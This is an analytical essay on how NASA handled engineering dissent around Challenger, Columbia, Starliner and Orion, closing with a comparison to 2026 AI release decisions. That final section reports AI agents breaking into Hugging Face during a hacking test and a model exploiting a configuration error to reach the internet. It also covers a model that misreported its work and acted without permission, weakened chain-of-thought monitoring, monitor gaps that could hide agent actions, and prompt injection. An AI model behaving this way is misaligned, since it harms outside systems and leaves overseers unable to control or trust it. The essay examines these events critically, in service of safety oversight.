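Marshall's handling of the booster joint fits this pattern. In July 1985 it ordered 72 steel case segments with a "capture feature", a lip that would stop the joint from opening. The test firing of the feature was delayed several months, to 13 February 1986, 16 days after the accident. People who thought the next crew might die would probably not have worked at that pace while they kept launching.

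During Columbia's flight, Linda Ham remarked that the rationale for flying with foam loss had been "lousy". Nothing shows that she doubted its conclusion, but a manager who knows that the reasons for a belief are poor has less excuse for relying on it.

### Groupthink

Groupthink, in which a group's cohesion keeps it from seriously considering alternatives, describes the years before the Challenger launch better than it describes the telephone conference, where people argued openly. *The Challenger Accident* cites two personnel specialists who ran management seminars at NASA from 1978 to 1982 and thought the whole agency was prone to it. NASA's managers had risen through the same internal career paths, had similar professional backgrounds and had grown overconfident from years of success.

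Mulloy told a Senate committee that NASA had got into "a group-think". He said NASA had seen the problem, recognized it, tested it and concluded that the risk was acceptable, and "When we started down that road we were on the road to an accident." He was describing a long series of decisions that each seemed reasonable, which is close to what Vaughan found.

### Vaughan's account

Vaughan had studied corporate misconduct before she took up Challenger, and she expected to find more of it. *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes her account of how she tested this. By her definition, misconduct required breaking rules, so she checked the three most controversial apparent violations against NASA's own requirements, using 122,000 pages of NASA documents, 160 interviews conducted for the Commission and interviews of her own. She concluded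 that the actions had been "completely in accordance with NASA rules". For example, a "waiver" sounded to outsiders like ignoring a requirement, but it was a formal procedure with its own paperwork.

She is right about the procedure, but Marshall had broken a rule by not telling the program manager about the launch constraint that Mulloy kept waiving.

Diane Vaughan published *The Challenger Launch Decision* in 1996. She later summarized its argument and extended it to Columbia in *NASA Cultures*, a section of a NASA history volume. She gives three causes, and in her view none of them would have been enough alone.

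The first organizational explanation is the normalization of deviance. When engineers and managers first accepted O-ring erosion, they set a precedent. The safety margin they calculated around the damage left room for worse damage later. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared NASA's "experience base" to an elastic waistband that stretched to fit each new anomaly.

The warnings were also hard to interpret as they arrived. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by flights without any, and engineers thought they had fixed the cause. Others looked like flukes, as after the cold launch of 51-C, when Thiokol called the weather the "worst case temperature change in Florida history" and nobody expected it to recur. Once erosion became frequent, it seemed to show that the joint was behaving as predicted. Thiokol's computer model, ORING, predicted that gas was unlikely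 to burn through a sealed primary ring, but the model was based on flights and tests that had never ended in catastrophe, so it was unlikely to predict one.

Vaughan's second cause is a culture of production. She argues that the White House and Congress gave NASA less money than its goals required, and that the agency responded by becoming more like a business. Schedules, efficiency and obedience to procedure came to matter alongside engineering. Managers and engineers learned to treat compromises between cost, schedule and safety as a normal part of the job. When they had followed every rule, they felt they had done everything possible to make the flight safe.

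The third cause, structural secrecy, is the way an organization's divisions can hide a danger from the people who could act on it, even if nobody intends to hide anything. Senior officials relied on project teams for their analysis. When a team judged a problem routine, the officials received that judgment rather than the evidence, in a briefing that got shorter at each level. NASA's safety staff depended for money and information on the programs they were checking, and its outside safety panel inspected too rarely to catch what the engineers did not flag. This explains how Marshall could report "no anomalies" without lying, but it does not explain why somebody chose to delete the sentence about temperature.

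Vaughan criticized the Rogers Commission for blaming poor communication on individual middle managers and treating schedule pressure as a problem NASA had created. The second criticism is a little unfair, because in its recommendations the Commission blamed the country's reliance on the shuttle for the pressure to fly more often. But she is right that the Commission aimed its remedies at NASA and not at the people who set NASA's budget.

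She also disputed Richard Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board agreed with her. The Board reasoned that a person playing Russian roulette knows he may die, while NASA's staff believed they had analyzed the damage and found it tolerable. This fairly describes what the staff believed, but Feynman's main point was that a safe flight proved little about the next one.

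### Did the managers follow the rules on the last night?

According to Vaughan, NASA had no procedure for reopening a decision to fly the night before a launch, so the participants in the telephone conference used the one they knew, the Flight Readiness Review. There, managers spoke for their organizations, and a contractor had to support a recommendation with numbers. Roger Boisjoly's argument from the color of soot did not meet that standard. Thiokol's charts also hurt its case because, as Aerossurance notes, they contained the same data the company had previously used to support launches.

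The engineers followed the same customs. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which relied on Vaughan's research here, some people on the call had useful information but did not feel qualified to offer it because they belonged to another specialty, had not worked on the O-rings recently, or assumed that others had better data. Thiokol's engineers were used to handing over their analysis and letting managers decide. In Vaughan's account, the discussion could have ended as it did without anyone being wicked or even careless.

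The witnesses disagreed about how ordinary the evening was. Frank Adams, the deputy manager of the booster project, said the questioning was the same as in thousands of meetings he had attended. But William Riehl, a Marshall materials engineer, wrote a note at the time asking whether anyone had ever expected Marshall to want to fly when Thiokol did not. Cecil Houston, Marshall's resident manager at Kennedy, told his Thiokol counterpart that he was surprised because Marshall was usually more conservative than Thiokol. Riehl's note deserves more weight than Adams's recollection because Riehl wrote it before anyone knew how the flight would end.

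Under the rules, Thiokol's initial recommendation not to launch was also enough to keep Challenger on the ground, until Jerald Mason, a senior vice president who seldom took part in such discussions, pressed for a management decision. Marshall's managers later argued that if anyone had abandoned NASA's traditions, it was Thiokol, whose executives had overruled the motor engineers in private.

It is also unclear whether Stanley Reinartz was following normal practice when he kept the dispute from Arnold Aldrich, the program manager. Cecil Houston thought that Reinartz and Mulloy should have told Aldrich, and said, "we had always done it before". He suspected that they did not want to tell a Johnson official because of the rivalry between Marshall and Johnson.

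Vaughan's theory explains why NASA accepted erosion better than it explains the last few hours before the launch. It accounts for Marshall's reaction, since after years of approvals Mulloy and Hardy believed that the joint was safe and that a contractor needed numbers to say otherwise. Thiokol's reversal fits the theory less well. The company's best experts on the seals had broken with the accepted view that evening, and their managers had presented the new advice to NASA before withdrawing it. The executives most likely changed their position because NASA, their customer, was displeased and they had inherited the old belief that the joint was safe.

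### "History as cause"

Sally Ride, who served on both investigations, said she heard "echoes" of Challenger in the loss of Columbia. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board devoted a chapter of its report, "History As Cause", to these echoes. Vaughan, who had joined the Board's staff, wrote most of the chapter. "History As Cause" argues that decisions by presidents, Congress and NASA's leaders shaped the agency's structure and culture, which in turn shaped how engineers and managers responded to new dangers.

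A manager who accepted the analysis of the foam strike on Columbia made a mistake, but other people's decisions months earlier had made that mistake more likely. As part of the cuts and reorganizations of the period, NASA's contractor Boeing was moving shuttle work from Huntington Beach, California, to Houston, and few experienced engineers were willing to move. In October 2002 the shuttle program predicted that this would make flights riskier through the end of 2003. Columbia's last flight was the first on which Boeing's Houston engineers ran their analysis without supervision from California. They used the Crater model on a piece of foam far larger than it could handle, and nobody asked the experts in Huntington Beach for help.

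The Board found many parallels between the two decisions besides the reversed burden of proof and the lack of test data. In both, managers responded to a new concern by repeating the program's earlier judgment that the problem was safe, and they relied on a contractor's highly uncertain analysis. The cases also differed in ways that affect how the theory applies.

| | Challenger | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
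| When engineers raised the alarm | The day before launch | During a 16-day flight |
| Who took part | 34 people on one call | Engineers at several centers, with video of the strike in wide circulation |
| Form of the discussion | Structured like a readiness review | Loose, spread over meetings and e-mail |
| Earlier warnings on paper | Memos of growing alarm | No such trail, according to the Board |
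| Safety staff | Nobody thought to call them | Attended meetings and concurred |
| Managers and procedure | Reverted to formal review habits | Worked informally while holding engineers to protocol |

The last row does not fit the picture of managers as rule-followers. NASA's regulations called for the Mission Management Team to meet every day during a flight, but Columbia's team had stopped doing so. Its managers also gave more weight to one tile expert's opinion, passed on through personal contacts, than to the engineers' analysis. Vaughan notes this difference herself.

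The Board also overstated some parallels between the two accidents. It wrote that NASA had raised the booster joint to Criticality 1 and then demoted it to 1R, much as it later downgraded foam. But the joint's rating stayed at 1, and some paperwork kept using the old 1R rating. Vaughan says NASA regarded foam damage as a maintenance matter from the first flight in 1981, but managers were still worried about it in the mid-1980s.

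Since Vaughan wrote much of the comparison, the Board's report does not independently confirm her theory. Her 1996 book is better evidence, because she finished it seven years before Columbia was lost. Aerossurance quotes the book's warning that NASA was again under the economic strain of 1986 and was cutting budgets, and that "History repeats". She said the conditions for another such failure had returned, though she did not predict a foam strike.

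The idea that accidents build up slowly has another weakness. The Board drew on Barry Turner, who studied 85 accidents and disasters and found that each had followed a long period in which people ignored or misread the signs. But Turner looked only at cases that ended badly. Plenty of organizations may live with small deviations for years without an accident, so a history of accepted anomalies does not by itself show that one is coming.

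### Does the explanation excuse anyone?

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board directly answered the obvious objection to Vaughan, that nobody is to blame if an organization caused the deaths, by writing that "individuals always must assume responsibility for their actions". But it objected to blaming only individuals, because removing the people involved gives the impression that the problem is solved, while their replacements work under the same pressures. The Board also thought that NASA's system had weakened personal responsibility. So many people signed the certificate at a Flight Readiness Review that, in effect, none of them was accountable for it.

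Vaughan goes further in *NASA Cultures*, writing that complacency, negligence and carelessness do not explain why NASA kept flying as the damage increased. That seems broadly right for the years of seal erosion. Managers at three levels accepted the argument for flying, and even Boisjoly was reassured by the secondary ring. But some people who had worked in the program thought the error was plain. Chris Kraft, a former director of Johnson, said in 1991 that the creed of manned spaceflight was that "you never fly with a known problem". Mulloy said in 1988 that if there was a fatal error, it was accepting the seal damage on flight 51-B. Both men spoke with hindsight, but Mulloy had no reason to make the case against himself.

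One way to judge individuals fairly is to ask whether colleagues with the same information acted differently. Houston thought Aldrich should have heard about the argument over the seals. Allan McDonald refused to sign Thiokol's recommendation. In 2003 Wayne Hale and Lambert Austin asked the military for pictures of Columbia's wing without waiting for permission, and Ham then looked for a formal requirement without asking the engineers who were analyzing the strike. NASA's culture made Reinartz's silence and Ham's omission easier, but not inevitable. By the same test, it is much harder to blame any one person for accepting the first eroded O-ring in 1981.

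According to Aerossurance, McDonald's book *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings* describes untruthful behavior by some NASA and Thiokol staff in the days and months after the Challenger accident. If he is right, they deserve blame for that, but it is weak evidence of what they believed on the night of the conference.

The Rogers Commission urged NASA to end Marshall's habit of keeping problems to itself, "whether by changes of personnel, organization, indoctrination or all three". NASA did change personnel, appointing new directors at Johnson, Kennedy and Marshall, where William Lucas had been in charge. By 1996, Vaughan found, few of the people who had held top positions at the time of Challenger were still there. So most of the people who might have been blamed for that accident, and most of those who had learned from it, had left well before the foam hit Columbia.

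## Did NASA change how it treats dissent?

To give worried engineers another place to take a warning, which replacing managers did not do, the Rogers Commission recommended a safety office outside the shuttle program, led by an associate administrator who reported directly to the head of NASA. The Commission wanted the office to have direct authority over safety work across NASA, enough staff to do it, and independence from the programs it would check. Joe Sutter, a member of the Commission, had concluded that the agency's structure "was a mess" and that no senior leader dealt only with safety, according to Scientific American's *With a Planned Moon Launch, NASA Must Put Safety First*.

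### The safety office after Challenger

NASA already had safety staff. After a fire killed three astronauts during a 1967 ground test, Congress set up the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel and told the agency to open safety offices at headquarters and at its human space flight centers. But these offices relied on funding from the programs they oversaw.

Administrator James Fletcher created the new headquarters safety office in July 1986 and abolished the post of chief engineer. The office's first head quickly began studies of in-flight anomalies, overtime and the shortage of spare parts. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the head of the office never had the direct authority the Rogers Commission had asked for, and that safety staff elsewhere in NASA still relied on the programs and centers for funding. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies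 for Congress, concluded that NASA "did not have an independent and effective safety organization". It recommended funding all safety staff centrally, which NASA had still not done in 2003.

In 1996 NASA began handing most shuttle operations to a single contractor. The agency dropped tens of thousands of mandatory government inspections and relied more on reviewing the contractor's performance. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel reviewed the arrangement that November and found that it had not created unacceptable risks. In 1999, after several close calls, a team chartered by NASA found that the shuttle program was using past success to justify more risk, that workers heard they should cut costs and staff while flying more often, and that information did not flow properly from the shop floor to managers. Another NASA team, formed to act on these findings, recommended seeking expert advice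 on removing barriers to communication.

When the Columbia investigation began, NASA officials described a culture in which any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem. The Board concluded that this did not reflect reality. The headquarters safety office had questioned the case for flying despite foam loss but had not stopped a launch, and its chief, Bryan O'Connor, had let the shuttle's managers decide whether to get images of Columbia's wing. After Challenger, the Rogers Commission had wanted a safety chief who did not have to defer to those managers.

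### Technical authority after Columbia

The Board recommended an independent authority over technical requirements, an independent safety program, and a reorganized office for integrating the shuttle's parts. It wanted NASA to separate technical decisions from responsibility for schedules and costs. Under the old system, Lawrence Mulloy could waive the launch constraint he had placed on the boosters he managed.

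Before the shuttle flew again, NASA needed only a detailed plan for these changes. It then had to report its progress to Congress every year. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board expected the memory of the accident to make everyone careful at first, but warned that this effect "will inevitably dissipate over time". It also expected some resistance inside NASA, and said that only the White House and Congress could enforce the recommendations.

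By 2024 NASA had three "technical authorities" who could give advice independently of a program's manager: the chief engineer, the chief of safety and mission assurance, and the chief health and medical officer. Each had staff working inside the program teams. Engineers could also register a formal dissent, and NASA (2024) described the agency-level Flight Readiness Review as the place to present it.

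*Lessons Learned from Challenger and Columbia Guide Starliner Decisions* quotes Russ DeLoach, then NASA's safety chief, as saying that program managers had "near unilateral decision making" at the time of both accidents. That describes Columbia better than Challenger, because in 1986 the program manager, Arnold Aldrich, never heard the engineers' objections. A technical authority could have helped the night before the launch only if its staff at Marshall had heard the dispute and called their own superiors. It would at least have given Ben Powers, who told his boss that he agreed with Thiokol, someone else to tell.

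### Bringing Starliner home empty

NASA tested the new arrangements in public in the summer of 2024, during the first crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule. NASA buys flights to the International Space Station as a service, and SpaceX's Crew Dragon had carried crews there since 2020. NASA wanted a second supplier so that a fault in one company's spacecraft would not leave it without a way to reach the station. Starliner launched on 5 June with Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams aboard for a planned stay of about eight days.

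On the way to the station, the capsule's software shut off five of its small maneuvering thrusters, and for a time the crew could not fully control the spacecraft. They recovered four thrusters and docked. Ground tests later showed that a Teflon part could heat up, swell and block the flow of propellant. But engineers could not work out how much the thrusters could fire before they lost power, and the capsule needed them to hold its position during the burn that would bring it out of orbit.

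In mid-August Ken Bowersox, who ran NASA's space operations, said the new structure "raises the volume" on the advice of safety and engineering experts. DeLoach said he was trying to combat "organizational silence" and accepted that this would slow the decision. When reporters raised rumors of formal dissents, officials replied that there was no decision yet to dissent from. According to The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024), DeLoach said managers had instead asked people whether they had the data they needed for a good decision, and most said they needed a little more work. Managers asked this before anyone had announced a decision, whereas Stanley Reinartz asked for objections to Challenger's launch only after Thiokol had recommended it.

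At the review on 24 August, all the NASA representatives favored bringing the capsule home empty, although SpaceNews reported that Bowersox and Steve Stich, who managed the commercial crew program, called it a very close decision. Boeing believed in its vehicle and was willing to fly the crew home. NASA's administrator, Bill Nelson, denied that politics played any part and cited the lessons of Challenger and Columbia, according to *How 2 fatal shuttle disasters weighed on NASA's decision*.

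NASA treated an unexplained fault in Boeing's Starliner as a reason not to carry people. It had an unusually good alternative, since the astronauts could live on the station and return on a Crew Dragon. The decision still meant that Wilmore and Williams stayed until March 2025, two other astronauts lost their seats on the next Dragon flight, and Boeing's program suffered a very public setback.

The empty capsule landed safely in New Mexico in September 2024. Stich said it was hard to watch a successful landing after that decision, but he still thought it was right. One thruster on the crew capsule had failed during the descent, and a backup took over. The Space Review judged at the time that none of the problems on the way down would have prevented a safe return with a crew. NASA's investigators later found that the failure had left only one thruster to control the capsule in that direction,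 and that losing that one too would have killed anyone aboard.

### What the investigators heard

Members of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel sat in on the discussions that summer. According to *NASA Safety Panel Praises NASA's Response To Starliner CFT Anomalies* (2024), the panel's chair, Susan Helms, praised NASA's "healthy safety culture" later that year, and another member, Kent Rominger, saw the number of people willing to speak up as a good sign.

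The team that NASA appointed in February 2025 to investigate the flight gave a much harsher account. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) describes the team's interviews with 66 people, from senior managers to line engineers, about how NASA and Boeing had made decisions. Some interviewees thought NASA had to show that Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it was safe. Some thought that managers in the commercial crew program and at Boeing were lobbying rather than analyzing data, and one compared disagreeing with them to "pushing a rock uphill". Meetings had no published agenda, so people attended all of them in case the crew's return was decided at one. One interviewee recalled yelling, and another described "probably the ugliest environment that I've been in".

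The Starliner investigators found that people saw the program's leaders as "overly risk-tolerant and dismissive of dissenting views", according to SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026). They also found that the commercial crew program, the space station program and Boeing had overlapping roles, which left it unclear who had the authority to decide. The reporter Joey Roulette wrote that an official told the investigators the teams had no clear path for resolving conflicts. So people had a formal right to dissent, but some of those involved did not see how a dispute would be resolved.

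The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Many interviewees placed the worst meetings early in the mission, and by late August NASA's representatives had reached a common view. The yelling is also a sign that people were disagreeing aloud, which few of Columbia's engineers did in front of managers. But the investigators found that the program's optimism discouraged dissent, and the panel could not tell from the meetings it attended how many people had decided not to speak up.

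The panel later became more critical. In December 2025 it argued that NASA should have declared a mishap or a "high-visibility close call" soon after Starliner docked. Charlie Precourt, a panel member and former astronaut, said this would have made it much clearer who had the authority to decide on the crew's return and how NASA would reach that decision. Without a declaration, the ambiguity lasted all summer, according to *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*. The panel asked NASA to write unambiguous criteria for declaring such events. This is a smaller reform than a new safety office, but it could matter, because in 2002 NASA's choice of a weaker label for the foam loss kept the problem out of the next flight's review papers.

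Jared Isaacman, who became administrator in December 2025, released the investigators' report in February 2026. They had finished it in November, before he took office. He classed the flight as a Type A mishap, NASA's most serious category, which covers the loss of both shuttles but also any accident that causes more than $2 million in damage. He said the most troubling failure was in "decision making and leadership", not hardware, and that the failures extended up to the administrator at the time.

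The report also criticized how NASA decided to launch a crew on Starliner. Thrusters had failed on both uncrewed flights, in 2019 and 2022, and tests before the 2019 flight had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than their qualification limits. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues". According to Aerospace America, Isaacman said that earlier inquiries had often stopped short of the cause, applied a fix, or "accepted the issue as an unexplained anomaly". NASA had closed foam anomalies in much the same way before the Columbia accident.

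A technical authority can do little about a danger if it lacks the data to see it. The investigators named three root causes, none of them technical. The first was NASA's "hands-off" approach in the program's early years, which left the agency knowing too little about the spacecraft it was accepting. The second was weak systems engineering at Boeing, and the third was a culture of accepting more risk in order to have two successful suppliers. For 41 months of the five years before the launch, a planned launch date was no more than six months away, and the investigators thought this pressure had worn people out and damaged trust.

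According to NASA, its aim of having two suppliers influenced engineering and operational decisions, "especially during and immediately after the mission". In the most important decision, however, NASA kept the astronauts off Boeing's Starliner capsule, against the commercial interests of a company it wanted to see succeed. The investigators' findings suggest that NASA in 2024 was better at stopping for a new problem in front of a worldwide audience than for a familiar one before launch.

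### The Orion heat shield

The dispute over Artemis II, the first flight to carry a crew in NASA's Orion capsule, was about a known flaw in the capsule's heat shield. The shield is made of blocks of Avcoat, a material that chars and wears away as it protects the capsule. When Orion flew around the Moon without a crew on Artemis I in 2022, pieces of charred material broke off in 103 places, leaving some holes more than an inch deep, according to *SLS Raumschiff ORION Update-74*.

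Engineers reproduced the heating in ground tests. They concluded that Orion's path home, a "skip" that dipped into the atmosphere and rose again before the final descent, had let gas build up inside the Avcoat until it cracked. NASA decided to fly Artemis II with nearly the same shield but on a more direct path, to avoid the conditions that caused the damage. It planned a more permeable version of Avcoat for later capsules.

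Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat shield researcher who flew on the first shuttle mission after Columbia, argued that NASA should first try the new path without a crew. He compared the plan to "playing Russian roulette" with the astronauts' lives, according to Live Science's *Artemis II heat shield aced its blistering reentry, ghostly underwater photo reveals*. Danny Olivas, another former astronaut, had served on an independent team that reviewed the damage. KQ2 reported that in a January 2026 interview he called it "a deviant heat shield" and said it was not one NASA would want to give its astronauts. But he disagreed with Camarda and thought NASA had done enough work on the risk, according to Scientific American.

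On 8 January 2026 Isaacman brought Camarda and Olivas together with NASA's heat shield engineers, the chair of the independent review and senior officials. He invited two reporters, one of whom described the arrangements in *Is Orion's heat shield really safe?*. Isaacman said at the start that he had reviewed the data and accepted the decision to fly. One of the invited critics, apparently Camarda, wrote in *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* that he had expected to discuss the technical problems, but that the meeting was "intended to show NASA's transparency" and he was not going to be allowed to present his position.

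In both accounts, Isaacman had settled the question before the critics arrived. George Hardy had also given his opinion early in the Challenger call, but Isaacman spoke after years of tests and an outside review, with almost three months left before launch. Opening the argument to reporters also did some good. A critic who had strongly opposed flying a crew wrote in Behind the Black's *Isaacman okays flying Artemis-2 manned despite heat shield questions* that a report of the meeting had somewhat allayed his fears.

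The meeting is weak evidence about dissent inside NASA, though, because Camarda no longer worked there and could campaign in public without contradicting a boss. An Orion engineer who shared his view would have had to decide, as Powers did, whether to contradict his or her boss.

Camarda had a reasonable argument. The capsule had never flown the new path with this shield, and if NASA had strictly applied the rule that untried conditions should hold a launch, it would have flown the capsule without a crew first. But NASA had a tested explanation for the damage, which its managers had never had for the foam. Whether that was enough depends on how much one trusts ground tests to predict what happens during a return from the Moon at 39 times the speed of sound.

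### What the safe landings showed

Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026 and splashed down on 10 April with its four astronauts unharmed. In October, NASA (2026) announced that further analysis had confirmed the heat shield performed as expected. The Vanguard USA's *NASA* (2026) reports that engineers counted nine places where char had broken off. They were still cutting samples from the shield for testing.

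The crew's safe return does little to settle who was right. Suppose a critic thought there was a 1 in 10 chance that the shield would fail, NASA thought it was 1 in 1,000, and an observer considered the two views equally likely. These are invented numbers, since neither side's estimate was that simple. After one safe flight, the observer should give the critic's view this probability:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.999) ≈ 0.47

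That would fall below 5 percent only after 29 safe flights in a row. For the same reason, one safe landing could not show that NASA's Starliner decision was too cautious.

The count of damaged places is much better evidence. National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test* reports that before the flight Howard Hu, who managed the Orion program, predicted some char loss but less than on Artemis I. If NASA had been wrong about the cause, there would have been little reason to expect a drop from 103 places to nine. The result supports the engineers' explanation of the damage. It is weaker evidence on whether NASA was right to test that explanation for the first time in flight with four people aboard, because that depends on what NASA knew on 1 April.

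The technical authorities also need enough experts to question a program's reasoning. According to NASA, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's 2025 annual report listed technical authority, the workforce and budgets among the agency's biggest challenges. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reports that budget cuts were shrinking NASA's staff to its smallest since 1960, and that the panel warned the agency was losing the technical oversight it needs to manage the Artemis missions safely.

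## What do the two accidents say about decisions to release AI models?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also have to decide whether to release a product whose flaws they only partly understand. Several writers have compared these decisions with NASA's, and events in 2026 provide cases for testing the comparison.

### Who makes the comparison

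*Reflections on safety* is an essay by a former spacecraft test engineer who now develops risk management standards for AI. It argues that AI companies are racing to train larger models while safety work lags behind, and that they do not fully understand their models, just as NASA did not understand its O-rings. Its example of good practice is SUBSAFE, a program the US Navy created in 1963, after the loss of the USS Thresher, to check the integrity of submarine hulls. The Navy has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine since. But SUBSAFE checks hulls against settled requirements, and nobody has agreed on such requirements for AI models.

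*The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes at length from an essay in which the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Diane Vaughan's idea of the normalization of deviance to AI. Rehberger wrote that companies increasingly let a model's output trigger actions that matter, although models do not follow instructions consistently, especially when an attacker has hidden instructions in text that the model reads. Usually nothing goes wrong, so companies skip human checks and "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". Richard Feynman made the same objection to NASA's reliance on past safe flights. The objection is stronger for AI, because attackers deliberately look for weak points.

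*What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, a forum post from 2026, compares NASA with Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Anthropic disclosed that it had used Claude Opus 4.6, under time pressure, to debug the software that tested the same model, and called this a risk it was monitoring. The post likens this to O-ring erosion, a known problem that managers accepted instead of fixing. It also claims that Anthropic promised in 2023 to define its fourth level of safeguards before training models that needed the third, and had still not done so by April 2026. If that is right, it resembles NASA's decision to postpone the deadline for explaining the foam loss until after the next two flights. The post is less convincing when it compares Anthropic's safety researchers to the engineers Thiokol overruled, because it names nobody at Anthropic who advised against a release.

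### Which decisions resemble a launch?

An AI model can do damage before its public release, which is the obvious counterpart to a launch. In July 2026, agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) run by OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a software company. The agents were taking a test of their hacking skills, so the decision that mattered was the decision to run the test.

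Companies also use new models internally before they sell them. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had paused its staff's access to a model built for long tasks because the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. The company added new tests and monitoring before restoring limited access.

Deciding to continue a training run can be similar to deciding to release a model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards its successes. If the model has tools such as a web connection, its attempts can affect the outside world. In September 2026, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access.

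OpenAI's formal rules have moved in this direction. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covered models released to the public but only some risks from internal use. By November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needed one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before release.

### "Cannot rule out"

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal.

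Rockwell had used similar words about the ice on Challenger's launch pad when it told NASA it could not assure that launching was safe. NASA's managers took this to mean the risk was small, though unmeasured, and launched. OpenAI instead responded to its uncertainty by pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

Eleven days later OpenAI went further. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. The company cited the Hugging Face attack, the evidence about Astra, and the growing risk of developing and testing such models internally. When its monitoring system raises one of the most serious alerts, staff are now expected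 to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Columbia's engineers, by contrast, had to show that the danger was real before managers would act.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring, a precaution, added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered. Outsiders cannot tell how large that cost was compared with the risk.

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was critical but that its safeguards were good enough for release. As evidence, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests in tests with prompts designed to get around its restrictions, compared with 59 percent for the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set decoy targets, based on the Hugging Face attack, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. Without its usual safeguards,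 GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did.

These are large improvements, but they do not show how much risk remains. If each forbidden request had an independent 8.5 percent chance of getting through, someone who tried 20 times would have about an 83 percent chance (1 − 0.915^20) of succeeding at least once. The real chance should be lower, because OpenAI also uses separate filters and watches suspicious accounts. The decoy test was modeled on the last accident, so good results on it are weaker evidence about other kinds of failure.

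### Counting on a backup

OpenAI described its monitoring as a second layer of defense in case a model tries to do something unauthorized. The monitors rely partly on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. But according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, OpenAI's published tests showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". One apparent reason is a design change that passes information through some of the model's layers more than once before it writes anything, so it can do more of its reasoning unseen. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that Astra's chain of computation was at most about twice as long as that of GPT-4, a much older model, but said he shared the worry about losing the ability to monitor models.

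This resembles what happened with the booster joint. Marshall's managers kept relying on the secondary O-ring after their own tests showed it might not seal. OpenAI published its bad result, though, and its monitors also examine the model's actions and internal activity. Several imperfect safeguards can still give good protection if they fail independently. But cold weather threatened both O-rings at once, and a more capable model might likewise get around more than one safeguard.

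### The model that OpenAI held back

In late September OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the new model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done, pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

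The decision shows that internal tests can stop a release. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would accept a large loss for safety, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the decision part of the normal course of business and said the model would not have been good for users. The reported faults were also measured against the previous model. That comparison catches a model that is worse than its predecessor, but a model that is no worse would pass even if the predecessor was dangerous. NASA's argument for flying STS-113 after a foam loss had the same weakness.

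On 28 September OpenAI proposed a stricter standard. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Ideally these would be safety cases, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* had suggested them for AI in 2024, arguing that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because models change in unexpected ways as they become more capable.

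A safety case puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead, but their argument may still be flawed. The National Research Council found NASA's justifications one-sided. Somebody with access to the evidence has to try to refute the case.

OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on 1 October, after cutting them off from the internet and having teams of AI agents try to break out. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study the risks of AI, had meanwhile reviewed OpenAI's internal systems. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, they found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the nonprofits it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the nonprofits had not verified the repairs.

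### How warnings travel inside AI companies

In July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development. Jasmine Wang of OpenAI, a signer quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, counted 1,386 names and guessed that they made up 8 to 10 percent of the staff at such companies. She said the letter asked the US government to act. These employees were much bolder than Ben Powers was at Marshall, but a specific objection would be more useful than a general letter to someone deciding about a particular model.

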